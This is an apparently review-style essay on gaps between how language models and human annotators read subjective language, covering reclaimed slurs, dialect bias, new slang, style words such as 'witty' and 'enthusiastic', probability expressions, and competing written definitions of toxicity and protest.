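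A platform often doesn't know who the author of a post is. For this reason, MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Italian and Spanish tweets, let teams use authors' profiles. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and a classifier that used this prediction. In Italian and Spanish, the classifier did about as well as a strong one without the prediction. Results also varied widely by language. The small system in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) had an F1 for reclaimed uses of 0.81 in Italian and 0.31 in English. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities at all because it supports surveillance. A list of people whom software has labelled gay or transgender would be dangerous in many places.

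### Dialect and the annotators' own assumptions

Annotators can also read a text with hostile assumptions, and models can learn this from them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of tweets in African American English. Models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators called it offensive significantly less often. Without that information, the annotators lacked the same context that models lacked in the slur studies.

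*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an older but still common toxicity classifier, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English. If researchers used the old labels to score a newer model that read the dialect correctly, they would count its correct answers as errors.

### Slang that changes after training

A word's connotation can also change while a model's training data stay fixed. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) studied 100 expressions that Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024, used in games, on social media and in videos. Mehta belongs to this generation. The study compared 24 speakers aged 11 to 14 with 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four models. Each group had to explain each expression's basic meaning, say how that meaning varied with context, and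 recognise possible harm.

| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young speakers | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the adults, and Claude did better than the moderators on context and harm, so the main divide was between young speakers and everyone else. If Mehta and Giunchiglia had used the moderators' answers as ground truth, a model could have scored well by misunderstanding the same things the moderators did.

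The older models treated slurs as hostile, whereas models often missed hostility in new slang. "Let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose, and the models classified the mocking use as supportive. They also classified "is it acoustic" as neutral, although "acoustic" can stand in for "autistic" as an insult. They were slow to detect that "skibidi sigma" had acquired negative connotations. Claude, the best of the four models, detected 75.8% of direct risks such as open bullying, 48.9% of disguised risks and 41.5% of risks caused by a change in meaning.

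The young speakers' lead is real but probably inflated. The researchers scored the models against interpretations that Generation Alpha speakers had validated, and they had worked out what the expressions meant partly through discussions with 24 participants of the same age. The young speakers also saw screenshots and imagined conversations, while the models received only the expression, and nobody can tell from "let him cook" alone whether the player is winning. The prompts told the models that these were Generation Alpha expressions, but knowing the speaker's age group was not enough to close the gap.

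Mehta and Giunchiglia also did not test whether the models failed because the meanings had changed after training. They could have compared expressions from before and after each model's training data ended. Larger studies of new words suggest that timing is only part of the explanation. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that had appeared in the news since 2020. Average scores on most tasks were between 30 and 50 out of 100, although most of the models came out after many of the words did. Lee and colleagues suggest that new words may be too rare in the training data. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on defining new Chinese words and new senses, and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, scored only 67.74%.

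New senses of old words may be harder for models to catch than new words. A model that has never seen "skibidi" has at least some reason to be uncertain about it, but it has seen "acoustic" many thousands of times in discussions of guitars. A useful experiment would give models three versions of the same conversation, one with the current slang, one with a plain paraphrase and one with an invented word. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) includes a test with invented words, which puts made-up drug slang into tweets about opioids. If a model interpreted the invented word correctly from the conversation but misread "acoustic", the old meaning would be causing the error.

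Labels also go out of date. Mehta and Giunchiglia say that "kys" once stood for "know your self" and now means "kill yourself". A consensus label from the earlier period would be right for old posts but dangerously wrong for new ones, so a dataset of slang needs to record when people wrote the texts and when annotators labelled them.

### Whose agreement should count

One objection to treating the in-group's answers as correct is that its annotators may agree that a post is inoffensive when other gender-queer people, or most readers, would find it offensive. The six gender-queer annotators came from one organisation, and the four who gave their age were between 25 and 34. Chance and colleagues interviewed a transgender person who did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging more to gay men who are not transgender. For that person, a gay man and a transgender woman are not in the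 same in-group, although the annotation task placed both in one community.

To compare in-group and out-group opinions, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group discussed and three from outsiders. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders usually saw more toxicity, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they saw less in posts about Asians. In *STAR* (2024), a study of conversations with chatbots, insiders reported hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes in 45% of the dialogues, compared with 30% for outsiders. Using in-group labels therefore does not always make moderation more permissive.

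Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard for toxicity. Existing moderation tools matched those labels on only 63.6% of posts on average, barely more than the roughly 60% a tool would match by calling every post harmless. But in-group annotators often disagreed with each other (alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group), which makes their labels a weak standard.

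The right group of annotators depends on what the label is for. To find out what a speaker meant, researchers should ask people who use the word that way. Eighteen parents who all think "let him cook" is about food would agree perfectly but miss the insult. To find out whether a post hurts the people it refers to, researchers should ask those people, including members who dislike the reclaimed use. To predict how readers in general will react, they need a sample of those readers. Where annotators come from also matters, since *D3CODE* (2024) found that recruiting them from particular regions can produce very different labels for offensiveness.

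A majority vote mixes these purposes. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that it often hides the opinion of the group a statement targets. If one of five annotators belongs to that group, the other four can outvote that person every time, and high overall agreement will make the result look reliable. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the groups' answers separate and scoring the model against each.

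A platform still has to keep the post or remove it. It can ask community members what the post means and then apply its own rule, but if the members disagree, someone has to choose between their readings. Chance and colleagues' interviewee saw no easy way to choose, because removing a post to protect one member may harm another who uses the word with pride.

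## "Witty" and "enthusiastic" as instructions to a model

A model can also interpret a word differently from people when it writes text instead of labelling it. Most people who ask for an enthusiastic article expect lively prose. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for instructions whose effect on a model's text conflicts with what people expect. They tested two small models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which are now well out of date. Requests for wit made the text more harassing, and requests for enthusiasm made it more dishonest.

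### Comparing what a phrase does with what people expect

The method compares two tables. One records which phrases change a model's text in similar ways, and the other records which phrases people expect to go together.

To build the model's table, the researchers had the model answer 100 ethical questions and then edit each answer to fit a phrase such as "witty". They also wrote a plain prompt that asked for an edit without naming any quality. They then calculated how the model's internal representation of the plain prompt would have to change to make the witty edit more probable. The vector for a phrase *w* is

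e(w) = average of ∇ log p(o_w | x₀)

Here x₀ is the plain prompt, o_w is the text the model wrote when given the phrase, and p is the probability of that text after the plain prompt. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the influence of any one topic.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For Mistral, Jones and colleagues counted two phrases as similar if the value was at least 0.93 and as dissimilar if it was below −0.1. For Llama 3, the thresholds were 0.98 and −0.5. They treated everything in between as neutral.

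For the second table, the researchers recruited ten annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A typical question was whether someone who edits a text to be more professional should expect it to become more disrespectful. The annotators could answer "expected", "unexpected" or "unsure". Labelling all 27,084 pairs of phrases would have cost too much, so the researchers chose 1,260 that were similar or dissimilar in the model's table. Three annotators judged each pair, and a pair counted as expected or unexpected only if all three agreed. All three agreed on most pairs and gave three different answers on fewer than 4%. If they had guessed at random, they would have agreed on only 11% of pairs and given three different answers on 22%.

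A conflict is a pair of phrases on which the two tables give opposite answers. Jones and colleagues call a conflict an unexpected side effect when the model's vectors for the two phrases are similar but people find the combination unexpected. They call it an inadequate update when the vectors are dissimilar but people expect the phrases to go together.

The method ignores pairs on which people have no strong expectation. If annotators are unsure whether clearer writing should also be more existential, either result from the model is acceptable. Requiring unanimity also removes many pairs that people understand differently. But the remaining pairs are extreme cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary instruction has a side effect.

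### How often the predicted side effects appeared

Jones and colleagues then tested the conflicts on new prompts. In one task the models edited answers to 100 additional ethical questions, and in the other they wrote articles, letters, memos and similar pieces on 100 topics. GPT-4 compared each text with one written without the phrase and chose, for example, the more harassing one. The success rate is the share of comparisons in which the predicted change appeared. As a baseline, the researchers tested pairs they had selected without using the model's vectors and that people found unexpected.

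| Task | Model | Success rate for predicted side effects | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing answers | Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Editing answers | Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Writing new pieces | Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| Writing new pieces | Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% |

GPT-4 was choosing between two texts, so a phrase with no effect would score about 50%, or less if there were ties. The baseline therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of all requests go wrong. The predicted side effects scored well above the baseline.

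The evidence for inadequate updates is much weaker. Llama 3's success rate of 61.5% in the editing task comes from only two pairs. Mistral's was 30.4% across 11 pairs, so its text usually changed in the way people expected.

### Wit, humour and enthusiasm

The best-known examples come from a version of the second table in which GPT-4 predicted what people would expect, but the annotators' own table contains similar pairs.

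| Request | Quality compared | Model and task | Text with the request chosen | Plain text chosen | No choice | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty | Harassing | Mistral, editing | 78% | 1% | 21% | GPT-4 |
| Witty | Harassing | Mistral, writing | 35% | 0% | 65% | GPT-4 |
| Enthusiastic | Dishonest | Llama 3, writing | 97% | 2% | 1% | GPT-4 |
| Enthusiastic | Obnoxious | Llama 3, writing | 99% | 1% | 0% | Annotators |
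| Humorous | Harassing | Mistral, editing | 84% | 0% | 16% | Annotators |
| Humorous | Demeaning | Mistral, editing | 100% | 0% | 0% | Annotators |

These percentages show only which text had more of a quality, not how much either had. One witty answer about prison labour included the joke that costs were "as cutthroat as a prison yard brawl". The joke is callous, but "harassing" seems a strong word for it. The enthusiastic article judged dishonest presented water vapour on Mars as a groundbreaking discovery by the James Webb Space Telescope. Astronomers had known about the vapour for decades, so the article hyped a real fact.

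The topic also matters. Mistral's witty writing was more harassing in 78% of comparisons when it edited answers to ethical questions, but in only 35% when it wrote about more ordinary topics. Its witty pieces on ordinary topics were still more insulting than the plain ones 96% of the time, so difficult subjects can't be the whole explanation.

For two of the pairs, human annotators confirmed the side effect that GPT-4 had reported. Three annotators compared 200 sets of texts and found the predicted effect in 97% of them, while GPT-4 found it in 86%.

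There is more reason to doubt the annotators' expectations. Their instructions defined a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, with "insulting, angry, hateful" as examples. Their unanimity about harassing humour therefore partly reflects this rule, much as the written definition of harm shaped agreement in the study of reclaimed slurs. Without the rule, some might have said that jokes often demean somebody. The annotators also considered text that was "more" professional or witty, whereas the prompts for new pieces called for text that was "maximally" so. A writer told to be as witty as possible about a serious subject may well offend people.

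People expect an enthusiastic article to be honest, even without a special rule. For requests like this, the models' behaviour violates a shared expectation. The result is weaker for humour, where the expectation may be too generous.

### Misunderstanding a word or writing badly

A model might know what "witty" means and still write poor jokes. The vectors in Jones and colleagues' method describe only the text a model produces, so a model that misunderstands wit could have the same vector as one that understands it but writes it badly.

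Later work gives some support to the idea that the fault lies in the writing. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and measured the results with fixed formulas, so no judge's reading of a word affected the scores. When asked only to make a text harder to read, models also tended to make it more formal. Llama 3.1 8B did better with several attempts, and the best of four rewrites had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The model could therefore produce suitable text but rarely did so on the first try. A formula picked the best attempt, so this doesn't show that the model could have recognised it.

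*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 common style words on eight models, including the newer GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In everyday conversations, asking for a friendly reply made the reply less professional in six of the eight models. For Gemma 4 31B, a judge model rated the friendly reply more professional than a neutral one in only 16% of comparisons. When the prompt asked for a friendly but professional reply, the figure rose to 61%. The model could evidently write more professionally when asked, but its usual friendly style made its replies less professional.

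Cho and colleagues suggest that a style word brings several habits with it. One of the Gemma models added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", offers of help and good wishes to its friendly replies, which made them warmer but less restrained. This resembles connotation in a labelling task, except that the associations affect what the model writes. These habits are also hard to separate. Across the 16 cases that the researchers tried to correct, naming the other quality in the prompt fixed the side effect in 14, but the quality originally requested became weaker on average.

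These results show that side effects persist in newer models, but they do not replicate the comparison with people. Cho and colleagues used the similarity of the words' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to judge what to expect. Many people would probably not be surprised that a friendlier reply is less professional.

In a stranger example, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B an invented word for single-sentence answers and then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking the unchanged model for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the invented word, from 37 sentences to four. The ordinary meaning of "lack" does not explain this effect, so clumsy writing is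 an unlikely cause. But "a lack answer" isn't normal English, so people may have no firm expectation for the model to violate.

To separate the two explanations for wit and enthusiasm, researchers could give Llama 3 the same questions as the annotators and have it compare its own texts. If it answered that enthusiasm should not bring dishonesty, but then judged its own enthusiastic article to be the more dishonest one, the problem would be in how it writes rather than how it interprets the words. People should also write witty answers to the same ethical questions. If readers found those answers harassing too, the annotators' expectation would be a poor guide to how people write when they try to be witty.

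The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has a bad writing habit, a user can ask for an article that is enthusiastic and accurate. If the model misunderstands "enthusiastic", a different word may work better, and Jones and colleagues suggest "energetic".

### "Likely", "possible" and other words for probability

Probability words allow a more exact comparison because people and models can both translate them into numbers. In a survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median reading was 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely", though readings varied considerably between people.

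Models mostly come close to the average human reading of expressions of probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions to 19 models, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to assign higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, so the human average falls between the two common readings, while the models' average is near the second.

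The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more consistent than the human ones. If the two words are exact opposites, their probabilities should add up to 100%. The human averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%.

Some models used the words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, and later asked what number that expression meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B missed by more than 27 points, worse than answering 50 every time. Jones and colleagues tested models of the same names and sizes, so their findings about style words may not apply to stronger models.

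Context can distort how a model interprets a word. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models to judge how sure a speaker was from words such as "likely". When nobody could know whether the statement was true, seven of the models answered much as people did. When the statement was about general knowledge, the models' answers about the speaker depended far more on their own beliefs about the statement than people's answers did. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), the older GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4, so a more capable model does not always interpret such words more like people do.

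A much larger gap appears when models use these words in their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o answer science questions and express its uncertainty in words. They then fitted a number to each phrase to best predict whether the answers were correct.

| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
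| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The zero for "likely" is hard to take literally. Two other phrases, "can" and "reasonable to assume", have exactly the same value as "very likely", which suggests the fit had few examples of each. The values also describe only one model on one set of questions.

More importantly, they measure how often GPT-4o was right, not how it interpreted the words. A person who says "very likely" and is right a third of the time is overconfident, but may still understand the phrase. Petridis and colleagues included GPT-4o in their tests, and it returned to within about seven points of the original number. Its problem with "very likely" therefore looks more like overconfidence in its answers than an unusual interpretation of the phrase.

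Human readings of a probability expression also vary with the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or, if its frequency is held constant, when its consequences are severe. A model that gives "likely" the same number for a light shower and a serious flood could match the average survey reading and still differ from what people understand in each case.

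## Toxicity under competing written definitions

People who judged "witty" or "likely" relied only on ordinary usage. Studies of toxic language usually have a written definition, but the definitions conflict. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". The message may be toxic under a rule for online games, because it insults a player, but it isn't toxic under a rule for hate speech, because it doesn't attack the player's race, religion or any other part of their identity.

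If a model disagrees with annotators only because it uses a different definition, giving it the annotators' definition should remove most of the disagreement. The same three researchers tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Supplying that definition raised accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

### The datasets and the models

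The study used five main datasets, each with its own rule.

| Dataset | Texts | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | 24,783 tweets | Hatred, insults or humiliation aimed at a group |
| Fox News | 1,528 comments on news articles | Threatening or demeaning people because of their identity |
| OLID | 14,100 tweets | Insults, threats and any swearing |
| GameTox | 53,000 chat messages from the game World of Tanks | Insults, threats, hate, extremism and anything else that spoils the game for others |
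| Jigsaw | 159,571 Wikipedia comments | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion |

The nine models, most of them from 2024, included GPT-4o mini, three versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset, first with only the name of the label, then with the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both. Each model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every answer.

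### Comparing a model's own definition with the dataset's

Casanova and colleagues tested how a model interprets a label by asking it to describe in its own words what content qualifies. They compared this description with the dataset's definition by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, averaged over six embedding models. They call this average definition-specific familiarity.

Comparing this score across datasets would be misleading. For the six models that the researchers broke down by dataset, familiarity averaged 0.80 on Twitter Hate and 0.46 on Jigsaw, and accuracy was also higher on Twitter Hate. But the Jigsaw definition is a single sentence and the others are much longer, which alone may lower the similarity. The researchers therefore removed the average differences between datasets and tested whether models with higher familiarity were more accurate on the same dataset.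 Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, including a sixth dataset added for this test, the partial correlation was 0.41, so familiarity accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy within datasets.

Models might also do well because they saw the texts in training. To test this, Casanova and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured in three ways how closely its continuation matched the rest. Models that reproduced more of the texts did no better at labelling them, with partial correlations between match and accuracy of −0.15 to −0.19.

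It is less clear whether familiarity itself improves accuracy. A more capable model may both write a better description of hate speech and label tweets more accurately, and the calculation does not control for general differences between models. If familiarity mattered because some models lacked the right definition, supplying it should have weakened the link. But the correlation was 0.53 when the prompt contained both the definition and examples. Casanova and colleagues think concepts learned in training continue to influence the labels, but differences in general ability would produce the same result.

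The correlation is also less certain than its reported 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.62 suggests. That interval matches the standard formula for 54 independent observations, but these observations come from only nine models. A check on detecting irony and subjective sentences gave a similar correlation of 0.34, but it used only 18 pairs, too few to rule out a correlation of zero.

### How many errors better instructions corrected

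The rescue rate is the share of a model's initial errors that it corrects when it receives a fuller prompt. If a model gets 200 texts wrong and a definition leads it to correct 70 of them, the rescue rate is 35%.

The overall rate was 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Casanova and colleagues interpret this as a limit on what better prompts can do. But they pooled all the fuller prompts, and in at least half of the attempts they had deliberately given the model another dataset's definition, so 34.8% does not measure how many errors the right instructions can correct.

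Average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt gave only the name of the label, 82.0% with the right definition, 81.5% with four examples, and 81.6% with both the definition and the examples.

Fuller prompts had a rescue rate of about a third but raised accuracy only slightly because they also caused new errors. The models were wrong on about 20% of texts at first, so correcting 34.8% of these errors would have added about seven points to accuracy if nothing else had changed. Average accuracy across the pooled prompts rose by less than one point, so the prompts must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as they fixed. When Mistral Small received the Twitter Hate definition for other datasets, it corrected 73.7% of its errors but also changed 21% of its correct answers to wrong ones. These changes roughly cancelled out because it had been right about 78% of the time at first.

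The right definition also did little to help models tell toxic texts from harmless ones. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averaged 0.868 without a definition and 0.864 with the right one. The definition seems mainly to have changed how readily the models applied the label.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The rescue rate was about 52% when a model's stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, but about 21% when it was above 90%. In a separate test on a sample of errors, the researchers gave six of the models examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected only 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the most confident ones. In this test the models had access to their earlier answers, which may have made them more likely to repeat those answers.

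Some of the confident "errors" may have been correct answers counted as wrong because the label was wrong. When a model keeps such an answer, the rescue rate falls.

Examples helped much more on the irony and subjectivity tasks, where average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.5% with a definition and to 78.8% with four labelled examples. Labelled examples can evidently convey what a dataset's labels mean better than a written definition can, although they were no better on toxicity.

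Adding detail to a definition does not reliably help either. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, divided 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as a list of protected characteristics or a statement that hate can be implicit. They combined these elements into new definitions and tested them with three older models on three datasets. With more detail, models sometimes missed fewer hateful texts and sometimes raised fewer false alarms, and the effect differed between models.

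### Giving models the wrong definition

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets. The six definitions included one from CONDA, another collection of game chat. The models applied the label less often when given narrow definitions, which required an attack on identity, and more often when given broad ones.

| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Shift in share labelled positive (points) | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
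|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Varies | Reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Twitter Hate | Narrow | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Fox News | Narrow | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| GameTox | Medium | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| OLID | Medium | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Jigsaw | Broad | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| CONDA | Broad | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models therefore responded to definitions, even though many of their errors persisted. The two findings are compatible if a definition mostly changes the labels of borderline texts. Newer models also respond, at least for political and social concepts. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) found that a new definition changed more of their labels than a paraphrase did. Results from 2024 models can't show whether confident errors also persist in newer models.

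Stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with a wrong one. Casanova and colleagues point out that stated confidence may only reflect a model's certainty under the rule it received. A person with the wrong codebook could be just as confident. High confidence is therefore not evidence that the prompt contains the right rule.

The Fox News definition seems to have worked better than the right ones, with 82.6% accuracy against 82.0%, but most of the difference comes from which datasets each average includes. The Fox News definition was "wrong" only for the other four datasets, so its average leaves out the Fox News comments. These were among the hardest for the models, and the average for the right definitions includes them. In the breakdown for six models, leaving out these comments raises accuracy without any definition from 79.6% to 81.5%.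 The Fox News definition gave 81.8% on the same four datasets, only 0.3 points more. Casanova and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a wrong definition may be closer to the model's own concept, or to how the annotators really labelled the texts.

Some results within a single dataset are harder to dismiss. On Jigsaw, the six models' accuracy was 70.5% with no definition and 77.4% with OLID's definition, which covers swearing and insults. This suggests that the Jigsaw annotators responded more to rude words than to whether a comment would drive someone away. However, the published breakdown omits accuracy with Jigsaw's own definition, which may have been as high or higher. On the Fox News comments, the Twitter Hate definition raised accuracy from 72.3% to 78.4%, but that definition, like the Fox News one, concerns attacks on identity, so it was not really the wrong definition for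 this dataset.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because accuracy varied by 17 points with the definition and by about 5 with the model. The 17-point difference comes from the Fox News comments alone. On the other four datasets, the best and worst of the swapped definitions differed by 5.6 to 8.3 points, so the advantage of choosing a better definition over choosing a better model is probably much smaller.

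### Labels that do not follow their own definition

A model that follows the written definition will score badly if the annotators departed from it. For the Twitter Hate dataset, described in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to label tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Their definition covered language meant to insult or humiliate members of a group. The annotators usually treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. The version of the definition that Casanova and colleagues gave the models lists gender among the protected attributes. A model that applied it consistently would label some sexist tweets as hate speech, and those labels would be scored as errors.

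Other labels look like plain mistakes. The annotators applied the hate speech label to a tweet that called curiosity a bitch and to another that condemned the name "Redskins" as racist. Davidson and colleagues think the annotators probably skimmed the tweets and reacted to single words. Their classifier, a simple statistical model trained on the same labels, correctly identified a few hateful tweets that the annotators had missed.

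Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, found 340 distinct messages in the GameTox training set that appeared more than once with conflicting labels. These accounted for 7,416 of the set's 42,959 texts, or 17.3%. Most of the conflicts were between "non-toxic" and "insult". The same word can be a joke between teammates or a real attack, and, as with the reclaimed slurs, a model given only the message cannot match both labels.

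### How closely the annotators agreed

These datasets show a model disagreeing with a human consensus only if the annotators agreed with each other. The reported agreement figures are mostly high, but several come from small or unusual samples. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Dataset | Reported agreement | Basis | Average accuracy of six models with no definition |
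|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | 92%, not corrected for chance | About 25,000 tweets, at least three annotators each | 90% |
| OLID | Fleiss' kappa 0.83 | 21 trial tweets, five annotators | 75% |
| GameTox | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | 500 messages, five annotators, after discussion | 90% |
| Fox News | Cohen's kappa 0.98 | 648 comments, two annotators | 72% |
| Jigsaw | Alpha about 0.5 | Wikipedia comments labelled "toxic" | 71% |

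The crowdsourcing company's 92% score for Twitter Hate makes agreement among the annotators look higher than it was. A majority labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the annotators unanimously gave only 1.3% that label. Across all three labels, they were unanimous on about two thirds of the tweets. If every tweet had exactly three annotators, a randomly chosen pair would agree on about 77% of tweets, and alpha would be just under 0.5. The models' 90% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Only 5.8% of the dataset is hate speech, so if the sample kept that proportion, a model that never applied the label would have scored about 94%.

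*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports a kappa of 0.83 for OLID from a trial with experts, but crowdworkers labelled the full dataset. The first two crowdworkers to label each tweet agreed about 60% of the time, although agreement required the same answer on whether the tweet was offensive, what type of offence it was and whom it targeted.

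*GameTox* (Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement among its annotators was 0.78 in a pilot and 0.91 after they discussed their disagreements. ChatGPT then suggested labels for the main dataset, and the five annotators divided up the messages to check those labels. Most final labels are therefore one person's decision about a model's suggestion. Later models' high accuracy on this dataset may partly reflect labeling tendencies they share with ChatGPT.

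The figure for Jigsaw comes from *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), which cites an alpha of 0.5 for toxicity in Wikipedia comments. *Ex Machina* (2016) found a similar alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks in such comments, with at least ten annotators per comment. The annotators disagreed with each other too much for the models' low accuracy to count as a departure from a firm consensus.

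Moderate agreement is also common in recent work. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers labelled 100 chat messages without seeing the model's answers. Their average kappa with the model was 0.53, almost the same as their average of 0.55 with one another.

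### The Fox News comments

The Fox News comments best fit the pattern. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) had two native English speakers discuss the rules and practise together before labelling. Their kappa of 0.98 means that they disagreed on only a handful of the 648 comments. The six models, given no definition, were right on 72.3% of their sample. If 28.5% of that sample was hateful, as in the full dataset, a model with this accuracy could have a kappa of at most 0.47. Accuracy reached 78.4% with the Twitter Hate definition, which would still limit kappa to at most 0.57.

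Gao and Huang attribute the high kappa to the annotators' thorough discussion, so some of the agreement may rest on shared understandings that are not in the written definition. The kappa also covers less than half the dataset, because one of the two annotators labelled the remaining 880 comments alone. When the two disagreed about a comment, it was labelled hateful.

The dataset also includes context that the models in Casanova and colleagues' study never received, because the prompts contained only the comment. One commenter wrote that Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, "would never say NO". This was a sexual insult, because the article was about a new German rape law based on the principle that "no means no". Another wrote, in misspelled Spanish, that without work there is no beer. That article was about work requirements for food stamps, and the comment implied that Latino immigrants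 abuse them. Neither comment is clearly hateful on its own, so a model could apply the definition correctly to the text it was given and still misclassify both.

When Gao and Huang gave their small 2017 classifiers the article's headline, the F1 score of their best neural network rose from 0.50 to 0.55. A current model would probably gain more, since it can connect a remark about "no" with a headline about rape law. Giving it the headline and thread would show how much of the gap comes from missing context. If the gap remained, the next step would be to examine what the two annotators had agreed on before they started.

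## Protest and terrorism: category names, written rules and revised definitions

In the toxicity study, the right definition barely improved the models' accuracy. Political science is a harder test of whether models follow written rules, because its codebooks often give ordinary words such as "protest" a special meaning.

### Is a strike a protest?

Suppose a news report describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over pay and staffing. Many people would call this a protest, but protest researchers disagree about whether strikes count. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions in four codebooks: ACE, from a research programme on extracting information from text; ACLED, from a widely used dataset on armed conflict and protest; CAMEO; and the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook.

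| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour strike | Included | Excluded unless people also demonstrate | Included | Not recorded |
| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included | Not mentioned |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a riot | Included |
| One person protesting | Excluded | Excluded | Included by implication | Included |
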